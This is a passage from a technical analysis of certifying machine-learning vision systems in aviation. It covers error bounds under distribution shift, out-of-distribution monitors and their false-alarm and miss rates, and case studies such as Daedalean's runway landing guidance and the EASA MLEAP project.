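The two limits can be far apart. The detector described earlier fails on 0.1% of ordinary images and 5% of those with a low sun. A low sun appears in 2% of the developer's images and 40% of a northern operator's. If the images otherwise match, the distance is 0.38 and M is 20.

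| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Error in the data | 0.2% |
| Actual error for the northern operator | 2.1% |
| Limit from the total variation distance | 38% |
| Limit from M | 4% |

The limit from M is much better here because it allows for the detector being right about most low-sun images. Its weakness is that a single situation missing from the data makes M infinite. The developer can combine the two ideas by setting aside a group of exceptional situations, which together have probability β in service, and applying M to the rest:

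E_Q ≤ M × E_P + β

Suppose the target is 10⁻⁵ and M is 2. The developer could show with 750,000 failure-free approaches that E_P is at most 4 × 10⁻⁶. They would then have to show that β is at most 2 × 10⁻⁶, which takes 1.5 million service flights without an exceptional situation. Both figures assume 95% confidence for each claim separately. The service flights do not need labelled runway corners, but someone must be able to recognize an exceptional situation. Engineers also have to justify the value of M for every cell of the ODD, and for differences within cells that no parameter describes.

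Machine-learning theorists have looked for a distance that ignores irrelevant differences. If the operator's camera has a slightly different colour balance, the total variation distance may be close to 1 although no detector is affected. Ben-David and colleagues (2010) therefore consider only differences that the model family could respond to:

E_Q ≤ E_P + D + λ

D is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the family, between how often the two models disagree in the data and how often they disagree in service. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors under P and Q that any one model in the family can achieve. If λ is large, the two tasks are too different for one model in the family to do both well.

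This bound has the advantage that D can be estimated from unlabelled images alone. At the failure rates required in avionics, however, it has the same problems as complexity bounds. A family of large networks can respond to almost any difference between the two distributions, so D may be hardly smaller than the total variation distance. With a VC dimension of one million, estimating D to within 10⁻⁵ by the standard formula takes more than 10¹⁸ images. λ would also have to be below 10⁻⁵, and nobody can measure it without labelled data from service. The bound explains why a detector might transfer to a new region, but it can't provide a usable failure rate.

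### The data needed to verify a match

An applicant who uses the additive limit to support an error of 10⁻⁵ has to show that the distance between the data and service is itself below 10⁻⁵. Statisticians know how many observations this takes. If the ODD has k cells and the expected frequency of each is known, a test that can tell an exact match from any mismatch of size ε or more needs on the order of

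√k / ε²

observations. The table leaves out constant factors and counts each approach as one observation, at the 38.7 million airline flights of 2025.

| Cells | Approaches for ε = 10⁻⁵ | Time at the world's current traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 370 years |
| 100 | 10¹¹ | 2,600 years |
| 10,000 | 10¹² | 26,000 years |
| 10⁸ | 10¹⁴ | 2.6 million years |

The failure-free test for the same error rate takes 300,000 approaches. Verifying its main assumption this way would take hundreds of millions of times as much work for an ODD with eight parameters. Even then, the check would cover only how often each cell occurs, not the images within it. An exact match is also unrealistic, because weather and traffic change from year to year. A test that tolerates small mismatches and rejects larger ones needs considerably more data.

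These figures are for the worst case, in which the mismatch consists of tiny differences spread over many cells. Finding a specific condition that the data lack takes much less. Suppose one flight in 10,000 lands on a newly resurfaced runway without markings, and the detector always fails there. This condition alone causes failures on 10⁻⁴ of flights, ten times the target. The probability that 10,000 randomly chosen flights don't include it is

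(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

With 30,000 flights, the probability falls to 5%, and with 46,000 to 1%.

A test-set bound already allows for rare conditions missing from the data, such as unmarked runways, if the flights are a random sample of service. After 10,000 flights without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is higher than the rate of landings on unmarked runways, about 1 × 10⁻⁴. With 300,000 flights, the developer would expect about 30 such landings and would almost certainly see the problem. The bound becomes misleading when engineers choose which flights to collect instead of sampling service at random. If they choose only airports with good markings, the data will contain no unmarked runways, however many flights they add from the same airports.

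There are probably many rare conditions, and a developer can estimate the total frequency of the unseen ones without knowing what they are. A method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates it as the number of conditions seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Suppose there are 100 rare conditions, each occurring on one flight in 10,000. A sample of 10,000 flights would contain about 37 of them exactly once, which gives an estimate of 37/10,000, or 0.37%. It would miss about 37 others, and their true total frequency is also about 0.37%.

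If the latest thousand flights still contain several conditions that nobody had seen before, the data are far from complete. Like the bound, the estimate requires the flights to be a random sample of service. It also depends on how finely people divide the conditions, and it can't count a condition that nobody notices as unusual.

### Synthetic images and deliberate oversampling

Real images of rare conditions are expensive, so developers add synthetic ones. EASA accepts this as a way to fill gaps, but says the test set should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data where appropriate, for example at the limits of the flight envelope. It also warns that using different cameras in development and service, or collecting all the data from one source, can cause errors.

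The LARD data set (Landing Approach Runway Detection), which Ducoffe and colleagues released in 2023, is mostly synthetic. Its training set has about 14,400 synthetic images made with Google Earth. Its test set has 2,212 synthetic images and 103 real ones from videos of landings on 38 runways. If a detector made no mistakes on the real images, the upper limit on its error rate would be 2.9% at 95% confidence. If runways rather than images are the right unit to count, the limit would be 7.6%.

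The total variation distance is useless for comparing synthetic and real images because a good discriminator can probably tell almost every rendered image from a photograph. The distance is then close to 1, and the limit on the error is vacuous. The developer can compare the detector's error rates on synthetic and real images directly, but the result is uncertain when there are few real images. If the detector fails on 22 of the 2,212 synthetic images (1%) and four of the 103 real ones (3.9%), the 95% confidence interval for its error rate on real images runs from about 1% to 10%. That rate could therefore be about the same as the rate on synthetic images or ten times as high.

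The developer can make a sharper comparison by pairing each real image with a synthetic twin rendered from the same position, with the same weather and time of day. The detector's error rate on real images is then at most its error rate on the twins plus the share of pairs in which it fails only on the real image. The developer can measure the first term with any number of synthetic images, provided they show the same mix of situations. The second term requires real images, and showing that it is below 10⁻⁵ takes 300,000 pairs without such a failure, which is as many real images as the developer would need without a simulator. Synthetic images can help the developer find a detector's weaknesses, but on this reasoning they can't replace the real test at the same failure rate.

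Developers can also over-represent a rare condition in the real images they record and correct for this with weights, as in importance sampling. If a low sun occurs in 2% of service images but half of the recorded ones, low-sun images get a weight of 0.04 and the others 1.96. Unequal weights make the estimated error less precise. With these weights, 300,000 images give about as much precision as 156,000 from ordinary service, although the developer learns far more about the low sun. The loss of precision is greater when the data contain too little of an important condition. If a low sun occurs in 2% of the data and 40% of service, its weight is 20, and 300,000 images give only about as much precision as 36,000 from service. Weighting cannot correct for a condition that is missing from the data.

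The weight given to each condition must also match how often it occurs in service. If a low sun occurs in 4% of service images instead of the assumed 2%, it contributes twice as much to the error as the developer calculated. The developer can estimate many of these frequencies without camera images, using weather archives, flight schedules and the position of the sun. These sources are less helpful for conditions that nobody records, such as dirt on the camera or the state of runway paint.

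### Drift after approval

Data that match the operating conditions at the time of approval may not match them later. Airlines open new routes, airports change their lighting and cameras age. EASA calls the resulting loss of accuracy model drift. The network stays the same, because EASA does not currently accept systems that continue to learn in service.

The applicant can deal with deliberate changes in advance. When the applicant moves an approved function to another airport, EASA expects no new network design, but the applicant has to reconsider the limits of the ODD and collect data for the new conditions. The objectives for providing and verifying a generalization bound, LM-04 and LM-14, apply again.

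For gradual changes, the developer can build in a margin using the limit M × E_P. If the detector must have an error of at most 10⁻⁵ and the test supports 5 × 10⁻⁶, the detector still meets the requirement after any change in which no situation becomes more than twice as common. The test then needs 600,000 failure-free approaches instead of 300,000. Covering an increase in low-sun approaches from 2% to 40% would require six million. The margin covers only changes in the frequency of situations that the data already contain.

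EASA addresses the rest through analysis of service data under SA-02 and SA-03, which it calls continuous safety assessment. Airworthiness rules already require manufacturers to collect and investigate reports of problems with their products, and EASA wants these processes adapted for machine learning. EASA also suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage data drift after deployment.

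Changes in common conditions are easy to detect. If the share of flights with a low sun rises from 4% to 10%, about 325 independent flights are usually enough to show it with few false alarms. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each making 3,000 flights a year, completes that many in less than a day. Monitoring has to continue for longer than that, because aircraft in the same region share their weather and the sun's height changes with the season.

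Changes in rare conditions take much longer to detect. Suppose a new type of runway lighting causes the detector to fail every time, and its share of approaches rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. The same fleet, making 300,000 approaches a year, would encounter the lighting about three times a year. Analysts could find these cases afterwards by comparing the detector's output with the aircraft's recorded position. By then the detector would have misled three crews, unless an in-flight check had flagged the images as unfamiliar.

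## Detecting inputs that the bound does not cover

An in-flight monitor checks each image and withholds the network's output if something looks wrong. The runway detector needs one because its bound covers only inputs from the distribution that supplied the development data. If construction sheeting covers part of the runway, the detector may still find the corners, but the bound doesn't limit how often it fails on such images. These are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning that the distribution would never, or almost never, produce them. Cima and colleagues treat OOD detection as an essential component that needs much the same statistical analysis as the network. They want developers to quantify the probability that an OOD input goes undetected.

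A monitor that checks one image at a time cannot detect a change in how often each kind of image occurs. If an operator moves north and a low sun becomes more common, the error rate may rise tenfold even though every image still looks familiar. Only an analysis of many flights can detect this kind of change.

### Outside the ODD or unlike the data

An ODD check compares measured conditions, such as the distance to the runway, with the declared ranges. It usually applies fixed rules to readings from satellite navigation and other sensors, so engineers can verify it like conventional software. An OOD check compares the image with the development data, and usually has to learn from those data what is normal. The two checks can disagree in either direction:

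| | Image resembles the development data | Image does not |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions inside the ODD | Ordinary daylight approach | Runway partly under sheeting |
| Conditions outside the ODD | Approach that is too steep, but that the developer also filmed | Night approach in snow |

Development data can include many samples from outside the ODD. For one trial, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* found that 36% of 12,212 synthetic training images from the LARD runway collection fell outside the specified ODD, and removed them before training. An OOD check fitted to the full set would have accepted approaches the system was not meant to fly.

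*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the distinction with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. The ODD does include rare European signs, but the network may not have learned one if few training images show it. In the third case, the data are adequate, but the training settings leave the network unable to recognize a particular sign. Neither check would catch this, because the conditions are within the ODD and the image is similar to those in the training data.

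Researchers call inputs on which the network fails "out of model scope". To detect them, a monitor has to examine what the network did with the image. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) identifies three monitoring targets in EASA's guidance: the network's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation.

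### How the monitors work

Most monitors reduce each image to one or more scores and raise an alarm when a score crosses a threshold.

| Method | Input | Score | Threshold | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating parameters | Position, attitude, time of day | Value of each parameter | Declared ranges | Misses a condition that nobody listed |
| Image-quality metrics | The image | Brightness, contrast, entropy | Extreme values in the development data | Misses new content with ordinary statistics |
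| Autoencoder | The image | Reconstruction error | High percentile on familiar images | Rebuilds a simple but unfamiliar image well |
| Feature distance | The network's internal numbers | Distance from known examples | High percentile on familiar images | Network treats something new as something known |
| Confidence | The network's output | Score of the chosen answer | Minimum set on development data | Network is wrong and confident |
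| Disagreement | Outputs of several networks | Spread of the answers | High percentile on familiar images | All the networks make the same mistake |

Cima and colleagues define brightness as the average pixel intensity and contrast as the standard deviation of the pixels in a greyscale copy. Entropy ranges from zero for a uniformly grey image to eight bits for one where all 256 grey levels are equally common.

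These metrics usually describe the whole image, but the runway may fill only 1% of it. If glare turns that 1% from mid-grey to white, the average brightness rises by only about 1.3 levels out of 255. Cima and colleagues therefore suggest calculating the metrics for parts of the image as well. They also warn that adjusting images to a standard brightness can hide a problem. A dark image brightened to the usual level may still contain less information than one taken in good light.

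An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. An autoencoder trained on images of ordinary approaches should rebuild unfamiliar images with larger errors. But the error also depends on how detailed the image is, so the autoencoder may rebuild featureless fog almost perfectly and a familiar city poorly. The taxiing system that Cima and colleagues describe also used an autoencoder to look for out-of-distribution images, but the system's designers called the autoencoder "not a trusted component" and did not rely on it for safety.

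Other monitors use the network's features, the internal numbers it calculates before giving an answer. A monitor can measure how far a new image's features lie from those of the nearest development images. A simpler version sorts the features from correct detections into groups and records the range of each feature in each group. The ranges for each group form a box, and the monitor raises an alarm if a new image's features fall outside every box. Both methods fail if the network has learned to ignore the difference that matters. For example, if it ignores surface texture, sheeting and asphalt may produce the same features.

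Confidence scores need no extra network, but they can be very high for unfamiliar images. A classifier commonly calculates its confidence from the differences between the raw scores of the possible answers. With two possible answers and raw scores of 2 and 0, the confidence is 88%. If an unfamiliar image produces raw scores of 10 and 0, the confidence rises to 99.995%, although the answer is no better supported.

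Several separately trained networks should disagree about an unfamiliar image. Valentin argues that disagreement is good evidence of an out-of-distribution input, but that agreement does not prove an input is familiar. Networks with a similar structure can extend the same wrong pattern beyond their training data. If their outputs have a maximum value, they may all reach it, and some models default to the same answer for unfamiliar inputs. Valentin suggests combining networks built on different principles and conjectures that their agreement would be strong evidence of a familiar input. Running several large networks also takes more computing power, which is limited on board.

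### The monitor in the safety assessment

A monitor reduces the risk from OOD inputs but does not eliminate it. If "in" and "out" mean inside and outside the distribution behind the data, the probability of an undetected failure is at most

P(in) × error(in) + P(out) × P(missed) × error(out)

The bound limits error(in). Suppose this limit is 10⁻⁵ per approach, one approach in 1,000 is OOD, the monitor misses 5% of those, and the detector always fails when the monitor misses one. The second term is then

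10⁻³ × 0.05 × 1 = 5 × 10⁻⁵

Without the monitor, the risk from OOD approaches would be 10⁻³. The monitor makes the system much safer, but OOD approaches still contribute five times as much risk as all the others combined. The monitor could miss no more than 1% of them if their contribution is to fall to 10⁻⁵.

Assuming certain failure is safer than using a lower value for error(out), which can understate the risk. Suppose the detector fails on 10% of all OOD approaches and the monitor misses 5% of them. Multiplying the two gives 0.5% as the share of OOD approaches on which both fail. But the detector could fail on every approach the monitor misses, which would make the true share 5%. The product is valid only if error(out) is the error rate on the missed approaches.

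The monitor's miss rate also needs evidence. If the monitor detects every approach in a test of 59 OOD approaches, its miss rate is at most 5% with 95% confidence. A test of 299 without a miss lowers that bound to 1%. These samples are small, but they would have to be drawn at random from the OOD approaches that occur in service. As with a distribution discriminator, engineers can test the monitor only on conditions they have thought of. If the monitor always misses a kind of approach that makes up a tenth of OOD approaches in service, its miss rate is at least 10%, however well it does on the engineers' test set.

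The problem is hard to solve with a more sensitive threshold because that also produces more false alarms. At ten images a second, the monitor checks 36,000 images an hour, so a false alarm rate of 5% produces 1,800 alarms an hour, or 30 in a one-minute approach. If one image in 1,000 is OOD and the monitor catches 95% of those, fewer than 2% of its alarms are genuine. A tracking filter can bridge an occasional rejected image, but false alarms tend to cluster. On an unusually bright but harmless approach, the monitor might reject nearly every image and take the detector out of service.

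The developer would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 60,000 images to ensure at most one false alarm in 100 approaches. That requires a much less sensitive threshold, so the monitor would miss more OOD inputs.

### Limits on false alarms and misses

Developers can guarantee a limit on false alarms without knowing anything about OOD inputs. They calculate the monitor's score for n familiar calibration images and compare each new image with them, using a conformal p-value:

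p = (1 + number of calibration images with at least as high a score) / (n + 1)

Here, a higher score means a more unusual image. If 19 of 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, p is 0.02. The monitor raises an alarm when p is at most α. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the probability of a false alarm is at most α, by the same counting argument as for runway boxes. An α of one in 60,000 requires at least 59,999 calibration images.

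The guarantee holds for any score, including a useless one. If the monitor assigned each image a random number and α were 5%, it would reject 5% of familiar images, as guaranteed, but only 5% of OOD images.

Christensen and colleagues use a conformal threshold in their method for deriving an ODD from recorded data. In a collision-avoidance trial, they allowed the monitor to exclude 10% of valid inputs. They then tested it on states spread over the known ODD and its surroundings. It accepted only 59% of the valid states for vertical manoeuvres and 46% for horizontal ones, because the recorded data did not include large parts of the ODD. The guarantee still held, because it covered only inputs like the recorded ones.

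Christensen and colleagues also removed one region from the data for vertical manoeuvres and measured how often the monitor wrongly accepted states from it. The rate was 4.2%, and it fell to 0.55% when they gave the method examples from the region marked as forbidden. However, they offer no guarantee for unsafe regions that are missing from the examples. They left neural OOD detectors out of their method because such a detector would need its own training, assurance and ODD.

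*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows why a general limit on misses is impossible. Unless the inputs are restricted, no algorithm that trains only on familiar data is guaranteed to approach the best possible detector as the data grow, whatever the OOD inputs are. This holds for any useful family of detectors. One obstacle is overlap between familiar and OOD inputs. If some hazy images are familiar and others are OOD, the best decision about haze depends on how common each kind is in service, which cannot be learned from the training data.

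The problem can remain even if no image could belong to both groups. A detector has to accept some images it has never seen, or it would reject nearly every new approach. The images it accepts may include OOD inputs. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still impossible in this case under fairly mild conditions. One of these conditions is a finite VC dimension, which is normally enough for supervised learning.

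For detectors based on fully connected networks, they find that learning without overlap is possible only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are too many possible images for this to help in practice. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, each with 256 levels, which gives about 10 to the power of 1.9 million possible images.

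Detection is more promising when OOD images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend the results to a threshold-independent measure and conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They show that detection is possible if every OOD input lies more than a known distance from every familiar one. The detector can then accept any image within this distance of a development image and reject the rest. It never misses an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the data grow. They also confirm that a lack of overlap between OOD and familiar inputs is not enough on its own, even if the algorithm can keep asking for more data.

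The developer could still need a very large amount of data. Suppose the familiar inputs are divided into 100 million cells, each small enough that any two images in it are within the known distance. In the worst case, the developer would need about 3.7 billion independent images to bring false alarms down to 1%. The assumption is also hard to defend for runways, because two images of the same runway, with and without sheeting, may differ less than two ordinary images taken a minute apart.

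A monitor could avoid choosing a distance by using a generative model, which learns a probability density for images, and rejecting images whose density is low, but it may accept images unlike the training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained such models on the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and found that they gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs.

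For example, suppose each of the 786,432 values in an image independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest when every value is 0, which is a uniformly grey image. But almost every image from this distribution lies about 887 units from the grey image, so a grey image would practically never occur. A monitor that rejects images with low density would still accept it.

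### Results on aviation data

The runway trial in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* compared an ODD check, an OOD check and a feature monitor on 2,212 synthetic images. The ODD check used the aircraft's position and attitude. The OOD check used brightness, saturation, entropy and the number of edges, and the feature monitor used boxes. The researchers counted the detector as wrong if it missed the runway, reported a false one or placed its box too inaccurately, which happened on 20.2% of the images. They reported results as shares of all images, from which the following rates can be calculated:

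| Monitor | Failures missed | False alarms on correct outputs | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD check | 77% | 20% | 19.6% |
| OOD check | 80% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Feature monitor | 80% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 52% | 39% | 17.7% |

A monitor that rejected a fifth of the images at random would miss 80% of the failures and have a false alarm rate of 20%. The ODD and OOD checks did hardly better. The feature monitor was more selective, but with all three, the error rate on accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Many of the failures may have been slightly misplaced boxes on ordinary images, which the ODD and OOD checks were not designed to find. The researchers judge that the monitors reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

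The checks performed very differently on damaged images. With heavy noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images. The OOD check rejected every image, while the feature monitor missed 94% of the failures. With a moderate frosted blur, the OOD check missed about 84% of the failures. The researchers recommend using the OOD check first to remove clearly abnormal images, then the feature monitor.

Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues report a more encouraging result for a monitor that people can inspect. They split the features of a runway network into 512 recurring patterns and found that some responded to runway edges and markings and others to the visual style of a particular image source. They then used about 34 of these patterns in a simple formula to test whether the network had found enough evidence of a runway. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that in 96% of random pairs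 of one good and one bad image, it gave the good image the better score.

But the bad images were crops that left out all four runway corners, so the test did not include sheeting, glare or unusual markings. An AUROC of 0.96 also allows many errors. If the scores of good and bad images follow normal distributions with equal variance, a monitor with this AUROC misses about 20% of bad images at a false alarm rate of 5%, and about 95% at one false alarm in 60,000 images.

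Subtle abnormalities are also harder to detect. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) reports tests of methods that detect damaged drone propellers. On subtle damage, an autoencoder had a false alarm rate of 42% when it missed 20% of the faults, and 91% when it missed 5%. The paper's own method had false alarm rates of 20% and 69% at the same miss rates. On another drone with more obvious damage, the autoencoder reached an AUROC of 0.991, slightly better than the paper's method.

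### Catching only the failures

Some researchers reply that a monitor needs to recognize only those unfamiliar images on which the network fails. The trial's results in heavy fog support this view. The detector was still right on 71% of the foggy images, but the OOD check rejected 94% of these correct results. A monitor designed to detect only failures could have accepted them. It could also detect failures on familiar images, which would reduce the first term of the risk sum as well as the second.

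The feature monitor works on this principle. In the same fog, it rejected only 13% of the correct results but missed 73% of the failures.

Proving a low miss rate is also difficult when failures are rare. As with a pair of networks, it takes at least as much testing as evaluating the combined system directly. Damaged images produce failures much faster, but the feature monitor missed 80% of failures on the trial's ordinary images and 94% of those under heavy noise, so its miss rate on one kind of failure does not reliably predict its miss rate on another.

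## What happened when the argument was tried on aviation functions

Daedalean has built a real version of the imaginary runway detector in the earlier examples and flown it with FAA staff on board. Its landing system was also the use case for its first project with EASA, which ended in March 2020. The project mostly covered learning assurance in general terms and used the system to illustrate how a generalization bound could be used in a safety assessment. EASA called the resulting report a first major step, but noted that the work relied on certain assumptions and one specific use case.

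### Landing guidance from a camera

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) describes how Daedalean then applied the W-shaped process with the FAA. The project ran from September 2020 to September 2021, and the FAA published the report in May 2022, according to AVweb (2022).

A camera under the wing takes six 12-megapixel images a second. One network finds the runway, and conventional software crops the image around it and scales the crop to 128 by 128 pixels. A second network reduces the crop to six numbers, including the vanishing point, where the runway's long edges would meet if extended, and the distance in the image from that point to the threshold, the near end of the runway. Conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from these numbers and the runway's width, which it takes from a database, and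 a Kalman filter smooths the result. The designers chose not to rely on the runway's four corners because trees can hide them and a small error in one corner can cause a large error in altitude.

The ODD covers daylight approaches to marked, hard-surface runways, between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles out, with at least 4 km of visibility and the sun more than 5° above the horizon. Balduzzi and colleagues write that the joint frequencies of these conditions should be derived from the planned operations. They omit this derivation for brevity and analyse the frequencies in the collected data instead. Their analysis therefore does not establish whether the data match the operating distribution.

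The team used over 200,000 real images from 14 airports. Labelling them took about 1,100 hours, at about 20 seconds per image. The team added 30,000 synthetic images and used about 85% of the total for training. Cropping, rotating and otherwise altering these training images produced about 100 million training samples.

There are far fewer independent observations than images. An approach lasts about 90 seconds and yields 540 images, so 200,000 images correspond to only about 370 approaches. The altered images add no new approaches, and counting them would badly distort a complexity bound. If the second network's VC dimension equals the 2.25 million weights in each of its four copies, the textbook formula gives a vacuous bound for the roughly 195,000 original training images. With 100 million images, including the altered ones, the formula limits the generalization gap to 35 percentage points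 at 95% confidence, but that limit is not justified.

### Results without a test set

The project had no test set. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that the system was still in its design phase and that a suitable set would have taken too much time and money. Their safety assessment derives generalization guarantees from the mean and variance of the in-sample errors, but they could not check these guarantees on untouched data. EASA now asks for that check under LM-14. They used validation images instead, although developers normally use such images to choose between models.

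Each validation set had about 2,000 images, roughly as many as four landing approaches produce. The errors in threshold distance below come from one point in training, after the network had processed 27 million samples. The last column gives the share of errors no larger than the standard deviation the network reported. If the reported standard deviations were accurate and the errors followed a bell curve, this share would be 68%.

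| Validation images | Median error (pixels) | 95% of errors below (pixels) | Within reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images from the training approaches | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| New approaches, Buochs | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| New approaches, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| New approaches, Brno | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways absent from training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

The first row is weak evidence of generalization because some of its images were taken within a fraction of a second of a training image. On runways absent from training, the median error was 11 times as large. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorized some aspects of the training runways, and that it needs more varied data, a simpler design or stronger alterations of the images. The Brno result is also concerning, because its runway was in the training data and only the approaches were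 new.

The network was most overconfident where its errors were largest. If the errors on new runways follow a bell curve, the 27% in the last row means their true spread was about three times the network's estimate. A Kalman filter that used these estimates of spread would give the readings far too much weight.

The team also found a small systematic error in the vertical position of the vanishing point. Aircraft usually approach with their wings level, but the training process rotated the images at random, which added variety but made them less like real approaches. Some of the largest errors came from very distant or very close runways, and at least one came from a mislabeled image for which the network's output was correct.

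### What the flights added

On 31 March 2021 a Cessna 182 made two flights in Florida and flew eighteen approaches, not counting the final landing of each flight. The system performed well on its first approach, to a runway with 25 approaches in the training data. It began giving guidance 1.9 nautical miles out and stayed within 0.3° of the path measured by GPS for most of the way. The team assumed a GPS uncertainty of 10 metres, so the comparison could not reveal small errors.

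AVweb described the system's performance in the flights as robust on both trained and untrained runways. On one of the untrained runways, at Vero Beach, the system gave guidance on only two of four approaches. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the system failed to follow the right one. It detected that its estimates were very uncertain and gave no guidance, which is much safer than guiding the pilot to the wrong place. All three approaches to another untrained runway at the same airport went well, despite severe glare.

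Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges that looked like the ends of a runway. Balduzzi and colleagues consider images without a runway an important kind of OOD input for the second network. The system's OOD monitor was unfinished, so the team had switched it off for the flights.

Other problems came from outside the networks. The database had a slightly wrong width for one runway, which made the system underestimate the aircraft's distance and altitude. The onboard computer was too slow to run the first network more than once every 1.4 seconds, so the system lost the runway for a few seconds during sharp turns. A bound on either network's error would not cover these problems, so the safety assessment has to account for them separately.

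FAA pilots also reported that in the evening the system failed to detect a runway they could see themselves. The camera had a fixed aperture and a short maximum exposure, so its images were darker than what the pilots saw. This is a practical difficulty, even though the light during the final landing was well below the ODD limit.

Even if all eighteen approaches were independent and none counted as misleading, the upper bound on the probability of misleading guidance would be 15% per approach at 95% confidence. The limit for a major failure condition on a light single-engine airplane is 10⁻⁴, and demonstrating that would take about 30,000 independent approaches with no misleading guidance. Balduzzi and colleagues say their analysis, though limited in scope, contains all the elements of a complete safety assessment, but that is hard to accept without a test set. The analysis does contain most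 of the method, and the validation results exposed a serious weakness on new runways before anyone relied on the system.

The FAA planned to use the research in developing certification policy. But the report carries a notice that its findings are the authors' own and not FAA policy, so the report is not evidence that the FAA would accept this argument for a product.

### Detecting other aircraft

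For their second project, EASA and Daedalean chose the system that uses a camera to warn of nearby aircraft. Cima and colleagues cite its possible safety benefit, its value for more autonomous aircraft, and its complexity, which is typical of future products. The design is close to the first half of the landing system, so Balduzzi and colleagues referred to this case for their runway-finding network and concentrated on the landing system's second network.

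The limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for an unannounced loss of this system concerns only encounters with an aircraft on a collision course. If these occur once in 10,000 flight hours, and the assessment may take this into account, the system could miss one encounter in 1,000 and still meet the limit. At 95% confidence, 3,000 encounters without a miss would be enough to show this, but collecting them in ordinary flying would take 30 million hours.

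Test pilots could stage the encounters, but these would not be a random sample of the encounters that occur in service. The public edition omits the fault tree, so outsiders cannot check the company's own calculation.

### The MLEAP project

EASA commissioned the MLEAP project partly to refine LM-04 and LM-14. The project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with about €1.5 million of EU funding. Its task on generalization aimed to improve how well models handle new data and to obtain "quantifiable guarantees" (EASA, 2024). The MLEAP Consortium worked on three aviation functions: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and compressing the tables of a collision-avoidance system for drones.

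The speech data included 150 hours of Airbus recordings, with French and Chinese accents, and several public collections of about 1 to 21 hours each. The target was a word error rate of 10%. A transcript can contain extra words, so the error rate of a sentence can exceed 100%. The developer would have to cap the rate before using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate a generalization bound, because the inequality requires a score with a fixed upper limit. Speakers are also a better unit to count than words, since one unfamiliar accent can cause many errors.

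For damage inspection, the models had to recognize dents and lightning strikes in photographs. The consortium set a target of 95% accuracy, while EASA's presentation gives about 90% in one place and more than 95% in another. A test-set bound can easily support such figures. If a model is wrong on 4% of test images, about 1,300 independent images are enough to show with 95% confidence that its true error is below 5%. But if only 2% of photographs show damage, a model that never reports any is still 98% accurate. The consortium wanted the models to find all or most of the damage, so the developer should calculate the bound on photographs that show damage.

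The consortium also updated the 2020 report's classification of generalization bounds with newer methods. It warned that some norm-based measures correlate negatively with generalization, so a developer who used such a measure to choose a model could end up with a worse model. Later findings by Bazinet and colleagues agree with this warning, which is a good reason not to accept just any formula under LM-04. The consortium's list of common mistakes includes unsuitable ways of splitting the data, which can also undermine the check under LM-14. For example, if photographs of the same dent appear in both the training and test sets, the test may confirm a bound that fails on the next aircraft.

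MLEAP does not seem to have made complexity bounds practical for large networks. Christensen and colleagues still considered the bounds too loose more than two years after the project ended. MLEAP's speech and inspection targets are also far from the failure rates required of airborne functions, so meeting those targets would be little evidence that a runway detector fails less than once in 100,000 flight hours, as it must.

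### A study at the highest assurance level

A more recent FAA study, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), examines a network that helps an aircraft line up with the centre of the runway after touchdown. The network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance and heading from camera images, and an autopilot steers. The team, mostly from GE Aerospace, assumed that the function needs level A, two levels above the highest that EASA currently allows for machine learning.

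The case is based on the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not fit. The applicant argues that the specified behaviour is what users need (intent), that the product behaves as specified (correctness), and that any part of it not needed for that behaviour does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). The evidence includes the network's accuracy and training data, and the argument has to connect them to the hazards of the whole aircraft.

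This structure could make the assumptions behind a generalization bound easier to see, but it does not reduce the amount of data needed to support a low failure rate. The system is also hypothetical. The team chose it over three other candidates, giving the highest weight to factors such as publishability and FAA interest, and no weight to the maturity of existing verification evidence. This choice is reasonable for a study of safety arguments, but it leaves open whether anyone could gather the evidence for level A. The altitude-advice network from Collins Aerospace is much closer to ordinary certification, but it is only at level D and relies on test results.

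### Checking every input

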